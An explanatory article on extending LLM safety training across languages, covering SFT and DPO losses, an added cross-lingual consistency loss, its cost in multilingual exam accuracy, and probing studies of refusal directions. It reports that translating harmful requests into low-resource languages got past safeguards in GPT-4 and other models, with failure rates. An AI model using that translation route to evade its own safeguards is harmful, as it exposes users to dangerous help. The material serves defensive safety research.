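# Adding multilingual safety objectives to single-language safety training, and what they cost in general ability

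## Safety training in one language and the idea of an added objective

A large language model first learns to write by predicting text, usually in many languages. This stage, called pre-training, does not teach the model to treat dangerous requests differently from harmless ones. Developers therefore follow it with safety training, in which the model learns from examples how to respond when a user asks for help with a weapon, a fraud or self-harm. Most of those examples are in English. After such training, a model may refuse a harmful request in English but still answer it in a low-resource language, one with little text for a model to learn from, such as Swahili or Pashto.

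One remedy is a multilingual safety objective, an extra quantity that training minimises alongside the usual one. It is meant to extend the safety learned in English to other languages without anyone writing safe answers in each of them. The gain in measured safety can be large, but the model may score lower on exams, become less helpful on harmless requests, or lose some of its command of the user's own language.

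### Two ways to train for safety

Training reduces a loss, a single number that measures how far the model's behaviour is from what the developer wants. Safety training data usually consist of prompts, each with a chosen answer and a rejected one. *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (Pant, 2025) describes how the two most common methods use such data. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses only the chosen answers, while direct preference optimization (DPO) uses both.

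SFT trains the model to reproduce the chosen answers. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is its example answer, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of such pairs. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that dataset, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to $y$ after reading $x$. This is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens (words or pieces of words), so its logarithm is a sum. For a 20-token refusal, the loss is about 13.9 if the model gives each token a probability of 0.5, and it falls to about 2.1 if training raises each probability to 0.9. The formula does not include the unsafe answer, so SFT lowers that answer's probability only indirectly.

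DPO brings the unsafe answer in. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give its loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)\Big]$$

where

$$\Delta_w = \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x), \qquad \Delta_l = \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$$

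The preferred answer is $y_w$ (the "winner", which in safety training is the safe answer), and the dispreferred answer is $y_l$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model, normally taken after SFT. $\Delta_w$ is the change in the preferred answer's log-probability relative to the reference model, and $\Delta_l$ is the corresponding change for the dispreferred answer. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that the developer sets.

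The formula comes from an older and more laborious method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers first train a separate reward model $r(x,y)$ on human preferences. They then train the language model to maximize the reward minus a penalty of $\beta$ times its divergence from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution of that problem, in which the best model is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Subtracting one answer's reward from another's cancels this term and leaves the expression inside the brackets, so the language model serves as its own reward model.

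$\beta$ controls how strongly training penalizes moving away from the reference model, so a larger value leads to a smaller move. At the start the trained model and the reference model are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69. Suppose training then raises the log-probability of the safe answer by 5 and lowers that of the unsafe one by 5. The loss is still 0.31 with $\beta = 0.1$, so training keeps moving the model, but it is only 0.007 with $\beta = 0.5$, which leaves almost nothing to gain from moving further. The gradient, which sets the direction and size of each training step, also includes a weight that is large when the model ranks the pair wrongly and small when it ranks the pair correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weight could make the model degenerate.

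### Why the safeguards stop at the language border

If every prompt and answer in $\mathcal{D}$ is English, neither loss measures how the model responds in Swahili. Training can still change Swahili behaviour as a side effect, because all languages share the same parameters, but this effect can be weak. In *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, with DPO on 2,835 English examples. The share of answers to harmful prompts that a judge rated safe rose from 93% to 99% in English and from 53% to 71% in Bengali, but only from 6% to 7% in Swahili.

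Two studies from 2023 were the first to measure the problem. Both tested OpenAI models from June of that year, so their results are dated. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 520 harmful requests, in English and machine-translated into twelve other languages. The safeguard failed on fewer than 1% of the requests in English. The paper's best-known figure, 79%, is the share of requests for which the safeguard failed in at least one of four low-resource languages. The highest failure rate in a single language was 53%, and the rate was below 15% in each of the eight better-resourced languages.

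*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts that native speakers translated into nine languages. Later studies reuse it. Deng and colleagues counted a language as low-resource if it made up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to under 1% of the prompts in English, 3.6% in high-resource languages and 10.2% in low-resource ones. They attributed the gap to safety training being mainly in English, while pre-training covers many languages, and this is still the standard explanation. They also fine-tuned ChatGPT on safety data in several languages, which made unsafe answers rarer, but they noted that such training reduces usefulness somewhat.

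By 2026 the gap between low- and high-resource languages had largely closed in the leading commercial models, but not in all open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) reran MultiJail on 13 models and found a gap of practically zero for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, 8.8 percentage points for Mistral Large 3, and 17.4 for Llama 3.1-8B.

The measured gap depends a good deal on which languages are tested. In that rerun, where the low-resource languages were Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, Google's small open-weight model Gemma-2-9B had a gap of only 0.7 points. But when *SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) tested it on 100 harmful prompts in English and in Somali, the model refused all of them in English and 60 in Somali.

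The kind of failure also varies. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) measured refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately. It found that models often answered harmful requests in low-resource languages while still answering harmless ones, a selective failure that general confusion would not produce. In Somali, however, confusion accounts for much of the failure. Dahir also tested Qwen-2.5-7B on 50 harmless Somali prompts, and it gave a helpful answer to none of them. Training such a model to refuse in Somali would make it safer but no more useful to Somali speakers.

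### Adding a term to the loss

Bu and colleagues write the idea of an added objective as a weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{added}}$$

The alignment loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ is the loss that the existing safety training minimises, for example the SFT or DPO loss on English data. The added term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{added}}$ is a second loss that links the languages. In Bu and colleagues' method, it is a consistency loss, which pulls the model's internal representations of a prompt and its translations towards one direction. The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the added term, and when $\lambda = 0$, training is the same as it was without that term.

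Each training step follows the gradient of the alignment loss plus $\lambda$ times the gradient of the added term. The added term does not hinder progress on the alignment loss when the two gradients point the same way, but when they conflict, a larger $\lambda$ lowers the added term more and the alignment loss less. Values of $\lambda$ are hard to compare across experiments because losses have different scales, so a weight of 0.1 on one added term can affect training more than a weight of 1 on another.

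Researchers describe such terms as "plug-in" or "plug-and-play", meaning that a developer with a working English pipeline can keep its data, loss and training code and add one more term. Bu and colleagues tested this by adding their term to SFT, DPO and two other preference methods. Their term needs every training prompt in each language covered. They translated the prompts with GPT-4o, which increased the training text from about 0.6 million tokens to 1.8 million. The main saving is that the term needs no translated answers, since good answers in Pashto or Kurdish are much harder to get than translated questions.

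The parameters that minimise the sum of the old loss and the added term generally differ from those that minimise either one, so keeping the old loss does not guarantee the old result. Neither term measures general ability, such as whether the model can still solve an algebra problem in Bengali. The reference model in DPO limits drift, but it enters the loss only through the answers in the training data, which here are English answers to harmful prompts. General ability in other languages is therefore preserved only if the added term happens not to affect it.

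### Other routes to the same goal

Adding an objective to training is one of several ways to extend safety across languages. In the systematic review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) selected 50 studies from some 1,500 records and sorted the methods into data adaptation, objective optimization and mechanistic alignment.

Data adaptation means adding more or better training data in the languages concerned. It enlarges $\mathcal{D}$ and can leave the loss formula unchanged. The added work is in producing the data. CultureGuard, one of the review's examples, uses 386,000 samples in nine languages. Careful filtering can reduce the amount needed. In a Hindi study that the review describes, 40,000 carefully filtered translations matched or beat 200,000 unfiltered ones. Several entries in this family, including CultureGuard, train a separate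 filter to screen a model's inputs or outputs. They don't change the model, so their results provide little evidence about how safety training affects its abilities.

Mechanistic alignment changes the model's internals directly. Sparse Weight Editing, for example, is based on the finding that safety depends on a small subset of the parameters. It uses a formula to compute a correction to the model in one step, so it needs no training loss. Another method in the review copies whole layers from a model that is safe in a high-resource language into one that is expert in a low-resource language.

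Lemofouet and colleagues place the consistency loss under objective optimization, together with methods that replace the training objective outright. One of these is MPO (Multilingual reward gaP Optimization). The reward gap measures how much more likely the model is to give a safe answer than an unsafe one, and MPO trains the model to bring that gap in other languages into line with the gap in a dominant language. The review has no separate category for added terms, but the distinction matters when measuring the effect on general ability. A researcher can remove an added term, retrain with everything else equal, and attribute the difference to that term. When the whole objective is replaced, a comparison with ordinary DPO mixes the effect of the multilingual part with the effect of everything else that changed.

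### Measuring what is gained and what is lost

The safety rate is the share of answers to harmful prompts that a judge, now usually another language model, rates as safe. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful prompts on which the safeguard counts as having failed. The two rates may not add up to 100%, because some answers are neither safe nor harmful, such as gibberish or off-topic replies. Of 100 answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave to Dahir's harmful Somali prompts, 7 were refusals, 12 gave harmful help and 81 were neither. A very low safety rate in a low-resource language, such as the 6% for Swahili above, therefore does not necessarily mean that nearly every answer was harmful.

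Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. Dahir found it in 34% of the multilingual model Aya-23-8B's replies to harmless Somali prompts. Developers now track both harmful replies and over-refusal. In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports a harmless response rate of 94.67% for the model without a system prompt, and low over-refusal on sensitive topics. The harmless response rate covers seven languages, including English, Hindi and Korean, none of them low-resource.

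Researchers usually measure general ability with exams. MMLU is a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in English on 57 subjects, from law and physics to nutrition. MMMLU consists of professional human translations of MMLU into 14 languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba. Researchers often use a reduced version, MMMLU-lite, which has 25 questions per subject in each language. Neither exam requires the model to write a sentence, so the scores don't measure writing ability, among other things.

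The ability that a model loses through alignment training is its alignment tax. As a number it is a difference between two scores on the same exam, in percentage points, and its size depends on which model supplies the starting score. Let $S(M)$ be the score of model $M$. Write $M_0$ for the model before the experiment, $M_{\text{align}}$ for the model trained on the alignment loss alone, and $M_{\text{total}}$ for the model trained on the sum. Then

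$$\text{cost of the whole training} = S(M_0) - S(M_{\text{total}})$$

$$\text{cost of the added term} = S(M_{\text{align}}) - S(M_{\text{total}})$$

A positive number is a loss and a negative number a gain. The cost of the whole training equals the cost of the added term plus whatever the ordinary safety training had already cost. Bu and colleagues publish all three scores for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which makes both subtractions possible:

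| Exam | Before training | DPO alone | DPO with added term | Cost of whole training | Cost of added term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (English) | 76.37 | 76.22 | 76.30 | 0.07 | −0.08 |
| MMMLU-lite (14 languages) | 55.16 | 54.59 | 52.66 | 2.50 | 1.93 |

On the English exam, whether the score rose or fell depends on the baseline, though 0.08 points is only about eleven questions and hardly a gain. The loss on the multilingual exam is clearer. DPO alone lowered the score by 0.57 points and the added term lowered it by another 1.93, so most of the loss came from the term meant to help speakers of other languages. The total drop of 2.50 points is the relevant figure for choosing between the original model and the fully trained one, while the 1.93 matters to a developer who will run DPO anyway and is deciding whether to add the extra term.

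Even the larger figure covers only the training in this experiment. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct had already been through Alibaba's own instruction training before Bu and colleagues trained it further, and 93% of its answers to harmful English prompts were already safe. Neither subtraction includes any general ability lost during that earlier training.

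## How a loss for agreement between languages works

The added term behind those figures is the consistency loss, which Bu and colleagues call Multi-Lingual Consistency (MLC). It falls as the model's representations of a prompt and its translations line up along one direction. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2025) designed the formula in *Principled Multimodal Representation Learning* to bring together the representations of a video, its soundtrack, its subtitles and its caption. Bu and colleagues apply it to versions of a prompt in different languages instead.

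### From a prompt to a matrix

Each training prompt appears in $m$ languages. At every layer, the model computes a hidden state for each token, which is a vector of a few thousand numbers. The loss uses the hidden state of the last prompt token, by default from the final layer. A language model processes text from left to right, so only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole prompt. The model also predicts the first token of its answer from this state.

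Call this vector $h^{(\ell)}$ for language $\ell$. Two operations follow:

$$r^{(\ell)} = W h^{(\ell)} + b, \qquad z^{(\ell)} = \frac{r^{(\ell)}}{\lVert r^{(\ell)} \rVert}$$

The first operation is a linear projection. The matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ map the hidden state to a shorter vector, and training adjusts both along with the model. The second operation divides the result by its own length, so the vectors $z^{(\ell)}$ all have length 1 and differ only in direction. The dot product of two such vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they are opposite.

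The $m$ vectors form the columns of a matrix $Z$. Each prompt has its own $Z$, and the final loss is an average over the prompts in a training batch.

### Singular values and rank 1

Picture the columns of $Z$ as arrows of length 1 that start at the same point. Draw any straight line through that point and drop each arrow's shadow onto the line. Square the lengths of the shadows and add them up. Some line gives the largest possible total. That total is $\sigma_1^2$, the square of the first singular value, and the direction of the line is the leading direction $u_1$. Among the lines perpendicular to the first, the best one gives $\sigma_2^2$, and so on. Because every arrow has length 1, the squares always add up to $m$:

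$$\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots + \sigma_m^2 = m$$

With two arrows of length 1 set 60 degrees apart, the best line runs midway between them. Each arrow's projection onto that line has length 0.866, so $\sigma_1^2 = 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5$. The squared projections onto the line at right angles add up to the remaining 0.5.

A matrix has rank 1 when all its columns lie on a single line. In that case $\sigma_1^2 = m$ and the other singular values are zero. Bu and colleagues take this as the ideal: every translation of a prompt on one shared axis. Real representations fall short of it, and the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, a standard result of linear algebra, gives the shortfall. The rank-1 matrix closest to $Z$ is the one that replaces each arrow by its shadow on the leading direction. The squared error of that replacement is whatever the other directions hold:

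$$\min_{\text{rank}(\tilde Z)=1} \lVert Z - \tilde Z \rVert_F^2 \;=\; \sum_{j=2}^{m} \sigma_j^2 \;=\; m - \sigma_1^2$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all entries. The error for the two arrows above is 0.5. Reducing the error is therefore the same as raising $\sigma_1$, so a developer could train the model to make $\sigma_1$ large.

Bu and colleagues reject maximising $\sigma_1$ alone because they say it is "unbounded" and ignores the need to suppress competing directions. Neither objection holds for vectors of unit length. The squared singular values add up to $m$, so $\sigma_1$ can never exceed $\sqrt m$, and any rise in $\sigma_1^2$ lowers the sum of the other squares by the same amount. The paper's own derivation contains the identity that sets this limit, and Liu and colleagues prove that full alignment corresponds to $\sigma_1$ reaching it. The extra step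 Bu and colleagues add does change how training behaves, but for a different reason.

### The softmax and the gradient

The extra step is a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with the larger numbers getting disproportionately more. The share of singular value $j$ is

$$p_j = \frac{\exp(\sigma_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{m}\exp(\sigma_k/\tau)}$$

and the loss for one prompt is the negative logarithm of the first share:

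$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = -\log p_1 = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j=2}^{m} e^{-(\sigma_1-\sigma_j)/\tau}\Big)$$

In the second form, the loss depends only on the gaps between $\sigma_1$ and the other singular values. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive constant that sets the scale for these gaps. At $\tau = 0.2$, which Bu and colleagues recommend as a moderate setting, each increase of 0.2 in a gap divides the corresponding term of the sum by about 2.7. The loss is highest, at $\log m$, when all the vectors are perpendicular, and almost zero when they coincide.

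The gradient follows in two steps. Differentiating the loss with respect to the singular values gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}}{\partial \sigma_1} = \frac{p_1 - 1}{\tau}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}}{\partial \sigma_j} = \frac{p_j}{\tau} \quad (j \ge 2)$$

The first is negative and the others are positive, so a training step raises $\sigma_1$ and lowers the rest. The second step asks how the singular values respond to one language's vector. Write $v_{j\ell}$ for the coefficient that satisfies $u_j \cdot z^{(\ell)} = \sigma_j v_{j\ell}$; it records how much language $\ell$ contributes to direction $u_j$. Then

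$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}}{\partial z^{(\ell)}} = \frac{1}{\tau}\Big[(p_1 - 1)\,v_{1\ell}\,u_1 + \sum_{j=2}^{m} p_j\,v_{j\ell}\,u_j\Big]$$

Training moves against the gradient. It therefore adds some of the leading direction to each language's vector and removes some of every other direction.

The appendix of Bu and colleagues' paper prints this last formula with an extra factor of $1/\tau$. Their derivative with respect to $\sigma_j$ already contains $1/\tau$, and the formula for a single language multiplies by it again. Liu and colleagues make the same mistake in the corresponding place, although their gradient for the whole matrix is right. In a numerical check with two languages and $\tau = 0.2$, raising the cosine from 0.49 to 0.51 lowers the loss from 0.0765 to 0.0687, a slope of −0.39. The formula above also gives −0.39, while the version with the extra factor gives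 −1.95. The mistake doesn't affect training if the software differentiates the loss itself, as Liu and colleagues' published code does.

To reach the model, the gradient must still pass back through the division by length and the projection:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}}{\partial h^{(\ell)}} = \frac{1}{\lVert r^{(\ell)}\rVert}\,W^{\top}\big(I - z^{(\ell)} z^{(\ell)\top}\big)\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}}{\partial z^{(\ell)}}$$

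The bracket, in which $I$ is the identity matrix, removes the part of the gradient that would only lengthen or shorten the vector. The factor $W^{\top}$ limits the gradient to the parts of the hidden state that affect the projection's output. Since $W$ maps to a shorter vector, some parts of the hidden state don't affect the loss and aren't directly changed by it. The model can still represent languages differently in those parts. Bu and colleagues found that training without the projection reduced accuracy on multilingual exams more than training with it.

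### A worked example

Suppose that every pair among the $m$ vectors has the same cosine $c$, with $c$ at least 0. The matrix of all pairwise dot products, $Z^\top Z$, then has 1 on its diagonal and $c$ everywhere else. The squared singular values are the eigenvalues of this matrix, the factors by which it stretches certain vectors. It multiplies a vector of ones by $1+(m-1)c$, and any vector whose entries add up to zero by $1-c$. Hence

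$$\sigma_1 = \sqrt{1+(m-1)c}, \qquad \sigma_2 = \dots = \sigma_m = \sqrt{1-c}$$

For two languages with $c = 0.5$, these are 1.225 and 0.707. The gap is 0.518, and dividing by $\tau = 0.2$ gives 2.59. The loss is $\log(1 + e^{-2.59})$, or 0.072.

A plainer way to reward agreement is to average one minus the cosine over all pairs of languages. Bu and colleagues use this cosine loss as a comparison:

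$$\mathcal{L}_{\cos} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big(1 - \cos(z^{(i)}, z^{(j)})\big)$$

When the cosines all equal $c$, this loss is $1-c$ for any number of languages. The table compares the two losses at $\tau = 0.2$.

| Cosine $c$ of every pair | Consistency loss, 2 languages | Consistency loss, 10 languages | Cosine loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 2.303 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.474 | 0.718 | 0.9 |
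| 0.5 | 0.072 | 0.0025 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.00001 | 0.1 |

With ten languages, the consistency loss is nearly zero at a cosine of $c=0.5$, an angle of 60 degrees, while the cosine loss still has half its range left to fall. The slopes matter more than the values because they determine how strongly each loss pulls on the model. The cosine loss always falls by 1 per unit of $c$. The ten-language consistency loss has a slope of about −9.7 at $c=0.1$, so it pulls nearly ten times as hard there. The two slopes are equal somewhere between $c=0.2$ and $c=0.3$. The consistency loss's slope is only −0.03 at $c=0.5$ and −0.0002 at $c=0.9$.

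This early fading may explain why the consistency loss does less harm to multilingual exam accuracy. In Bu and colleagues' comparison, the cosine loss made the model slightly safer than the consistency loss did but lowered its accuracy much more. They attribute this to the cosine loss being a "harder" constraint. The slopes suggest that it is harder because it keeps pulling the languages together after they mostly agree, whereas the consistency loss nearly stops. This is an inference from the formulas, and confirming it would require recording the cosines during training, because the fading matters only if the vectors get past the point where it starts. A larger weight $\lambda$ would also multiply the pull at every cosine without changing the shape of the curve.

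If the inference is right, the benefit comes from the softmax and has little to do with rank 1. When all pairwise cosines equal $c$, the rank-1 error $m-\sigma_1^2$ equals $(m-1)(1-c)$, which is the cosine loss times a constant. Training directly on that error would therefore push the cosines up as steadily as the cosine loss does.

Lowering the temperature $\tau$ concentrates the pull at the beginning, when the vectors are nearly perpendicular, and weakens it once they partly agree. Bu and colleagues describe a larger $\tau$ as a stronger constraint, which is true only in the second case. For two languages at $c=0.5$, the loss is 0.47 at $\tau=1$, 0.072 at $\tau=0.2$, and only 0.00003 at $\tau=0.05$, the value that Liu and colleagues used for video and sound. For two nearly perpendicular vectors, the slope of the loss is close to $-1/(2\tau)$, which is −0.5 at $\tau=1$ and −2.5 at $\tau=0.2$.

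### When one language stands apart

Some real languages agree more closely than others, and the loss differs greatly between kinds of disagreement. The next table again uses ten languages and $\tau = 0.2$. In the last three rows, the vectors form two groups, with identical vectors within each group and perpendicular vectors across groups.

| Arrangement of ten vectors | Rank-1 error | Cosine loss | Consistency loss |
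|---|---|---|---|
| All perpendicular | 9 | 1.00 | 2.30 |
| Every pair at cosine 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.0025 |
| Five against five | 5 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Seven against three | 3 | 0.47 | 0.010 |
| Nine against one | 1 | 0.20 | 0.00005 |

The loss is large when two directions are equally strong, as they would be if five well-resourced languages shared one direction and five low-resource languages shared another. Bu and colleagues trained on five languages of each kind. But if nine languages agree and the tenth is orthogonal to them, $\sigma_1$ is 3, the next singular value is 1, and the softmax gives nearly all its weight to $\sigma_1$. The loss is then small, so the added term may do almost nothing for the tenth language, which needs the most help.

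Perpendicular groups are an idealisation, and the formula alone does not determine what happens in a trained model. In Bu and colleagues' main experiment, all ten languages, including Swahili, ended above 90% safe. A developer who adds one very poorly represented language to a long list of strong ones has less reason to expect that result.

### What the formula does not guarantee

A low loss means that the projected vectors lie near a single line through the origin, but they may point in opposite directions along it. Two opposite vectors ($c=-1$) give singular values of $\sqrt 2$ and 0, just as two identical ones ($c=1$) do. If a language's vector has a negative component along the leading direction, its coefficient $v_{1\ell}$ is negative and training pushes the vector further in the wrong direction, whereas the cosine loss would pull it back. Liu and colleagues rule this out by assuming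 that representations of the same item never have a negative cosine. Bu and colleagues adopt the rank-1 criterion in their derivation without stating that assumption. The assumption is plausible for translations of one sentence and easy to check before training.

The loss compares translations of one prompt at a time, so it would be just as low if every prompt, whatever its meaning, ended up on the same line. Liu and colleagues guard against this collapse with a second term that pushes the leading directions of different items apart. Removing that term lowered accuracy in finding the right video for a caption by 0.4 to 2.4 points on four datasets, so the collapse was mild in their setting. Bu and colleagues' total loss has no such term, but their alignment loss probably helps prevent collapse too, since a model that could not tell English prompts apart could not fit different answers to them.

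Training can also lower the loss by growing the bias $b$, without changing the model's hidden states. Suppose the projected hidden states $Wh^{(\ell)}$ of ten languages have length 1 and are all perpendicular, which gives the maximum loss of 2.30. If training then grows a bias of length 3, perpendicular to all of them, every pair of vectors has a cosine of 0.9 and the loss drops to 0.00001. The model doesn't use $W$ or $b$ to produce its answers, so its behaviour would not change either. In Bu and colleagues' experiments, behaviour changed a great deal, so training evidently did more than grow the bias. Still, a low loss is weak evidence that the model itself represents the languages alike.

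The formula treats English like any other language, as one of ten columns in $Z$, although Bu and colleagues write that their method aligns the other languages toward a strong anchor such as English. The leading direction is a compromise among all the columns, and when the cosines are equal, each language moves toward it by the same amount. Liu and colleagues present the lack of an anchor as an advantage. In safety training without an anchor, the added term can pull English toward Swahili as readily as Swahili toward English. Only the alignment loss favours the English behaviour, because it trains the model on safe English answers.

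#### From similar states to similar behaviour

The largest gap in the argument is between the model's hidden states and its behavior. Bu and colleagues assume that the consistency of answers is proportional to the similarity of the prompts' representations. They support this assumption with earlier studies but do not prove it mathematically.

*Semantic Fibers and Cross-Gram Interference* (Ahnouch and Elaachak, 2026) models refusal as a linear readout, in which the model takes the dot product of the hidden state with a fixed direction and refuses if the result exceeds a threshold. All translations of a prompt then get the same score exactly when this direction is perpendicular to every difference between their hidden states, which is a much weaker condition than requiring the hidden states to be alike. The translations get the same decision, even if their scores differ, as long as all the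 scores fall on one side of the threshold.

The consistency loss can be high when the model behaves the same way in two languages and low when it behaves differently. Suppose a hidden state has two components, where the first reflects language and the model refuses if the second is above 0. An English state of (0.71, 0.71) and a Swahili state of (−0.71, 0.71) are perpendicular, which gives the highest possible loss for two languages, yet both lead to refusal with the same score. An English state of (0.97, 0.22) and a Swahili state of (0.97, −0.22) have a cosine of 0.9 and a loss of only 0.005, but the model refuses in English and complies in Swahili. Making the vectors identical would remove this second mismatch, but the softmax leaves almost no gradient to align them further once the cosine reaches 0.9.

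The readout model also bears on how much general ability multilingual safety training needs to sacrifice. Ahnouch and Elaachak separate cases in which the readout picks up irrelevant differences between languages from cases in which the safety signal is mixed up with those differences. In the first case, recalibrating the readout can be enough, without changing the hidden states. In the second, no linear readout can fix the problem, so the representation has to change. In an intermediate case, which they found on the one real multilingual encoder they tested, an exact repair exists but amplifies noise so much that it does more harm than good. The consistency loss changes the representation in all of these cases, so it disturbs the representation more than necessary when a better readout would be enough. Their analysis is linear and rests mostly on synthetic data, so it indicates what is possible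 rather than what happens in Qwen or Gemma.

#### Harmless requests and the user's own language

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}$ does not depend on whether a prompt is harmful. It could be near zero for a model that complies with every request in every language, or for one that refuses them all. The alignment loss favors safe answers, but neither loss penalizes refusing an ordinary request in Bengali.

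*Multilingual Collaborative Defense for Large Language Models* (2025) approaches the same task differently, by freezing the model's parameters and training only a safety prompt, a set of vectors that accompanies the user's text. The first part of its loss pushes harmful requests toward refusal and harmless ones away from it. The second penalises the model for classing a harmful request as harmless. The third measures the distance between a central language's representation and the average of the others, and the fourth keeps the hidden states close to their values before training. Only the third part, which corresponds to the consistency loss, has a counterpart in the term that Bu and colleagues add.

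The missing protection matters because a hidden state also has to carry the information that makes the model answer in the right language. In a visual analysis of Llama 3, *AlignX* (2025) found that representations of different languages move closer together up to the middle layers and then separate into language-specific regions, from which the model produces its output. By default, the consistency loss acts on the last layer, after that separation. The model computes the probabilities of the first answer token directly from the last-layer hidden state of the last prompt token, so if this state were identical for an English and a Swahili prompt, both answers would tend to begin with the same word. The projection and the fading pull keep training from reaching that extreme, but Bu and colleagues observed that their trained model often answered low-resource prompts in English, which is consistent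 with this tendency.

A loss that aligned only safety-related features would avoid this, provided that safety and language occupy separate parts of the hidden state. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) examines that assumption and qualifies it. The consistency loss does not separate the two. Its projection can learn to extract any features that help the vectors line up, and nothing in the formula directs it to the features that refusal depends on.

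## Studies of hidden states that test the premise

When a model helps with a fraud in Amharic, its hidden states may not distinguish the request from a harmless one, or they may distinguish it without the model refusing. The answer looks the same either way, but Ahnouch and Elaachak's readout model implies that the repairs differ. If the distinction is missing, the hidden states need to change, which a consistency loss does. If it is present, a better readout may be enough.

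Researchers look for the distinction with a probe, a simple classifier that takes hidden states as input. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain the information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the hidden states while the model runs and see whether the answer changes.

### Harm that the model represents but does not act on

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* reports both kinds of experiment, on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages, but only 43.9% in six low-resource ones (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). The researchers averaged the hidden states of harmful prompts in the high-resource languages ($\mu_H$), did the same for harmless prompts ($\mu_N$), and used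 the difference to score every prompt:

$$v = \frac{\mu_H-\mu_N}{\lVert \mu_H-\mu_N\rVert}, \qquad s(x) = h(x)\cdot v$$

The direction $v$ points from harmless to harmful, and $s(x)$ measures how far the hidden state $h(x)$ of a prompt $x$ lies along $v$. Prompts in low-resource languages are not used to compute $v$.

The test was whether these scores still rank prompts in low-resource languages correctly. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was above 0.85 for most languages, including some in which the models seldom refused.

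The AUC depends only on the ranking of the scores. If every Swahili score drops by the same amount, the AUC stays the same, but fewer harmful prompts reach the level at which the model refuses. Harmful low-resource prompts did score lower in all three models. When the researchers added multiples of $v$ to the hidden states, refusals of harmful low-resource requests rose, which shows that the strength of the signal affects refusal. In Qwen, these languages needed a larger multiple than high-resource ones to reach their peak refusal rate.

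Strengthening the signal for every prompt would cause over-refusal, so the researchers added a gate, a small classifier that identifies which prompts to treat as harmful. They trained it on prompts in high-resource languages plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. The average refusal rate for harmful requests in low-resource languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while the rate for harmless ones rose from 9.9% to 12.7%. Accuracy on Global-MMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU that covers four of the six languages, rose by 0 to 0.6 points, depending on the model. The method does not change the model's parameters.

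The failures that remained fit the paper's title less well. In Gemma, 94% of them were prompts that the gate had missed. But the gate had caught 68% of them in Qwen and 50% in Llama, so in those cases the model received the stronger signal and still did not refuse. Qwen did worst in Amharic, where the gate caught 84% of harmful prompts but the model refused only 32%. The judge counted garbled answers as non-refusals, so in some of these cases Qwen may have been unable to write a refusal in Amharic.

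### A shared direction with uneven reach

Adding $v$ can only work if the direction has much the same effect in every language. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide the main evidence for this in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They computed a refusal direction in each of several languages and found the directions roughly parallel. They also showed by intervention that a direction taken from one language controls refusal in others. When they strengthened the English direction in Gemma-2-9B, compliance with harmful requests fell to zero in most of the 14 languages, but in Yoruba it fell only from 58% to 28%.

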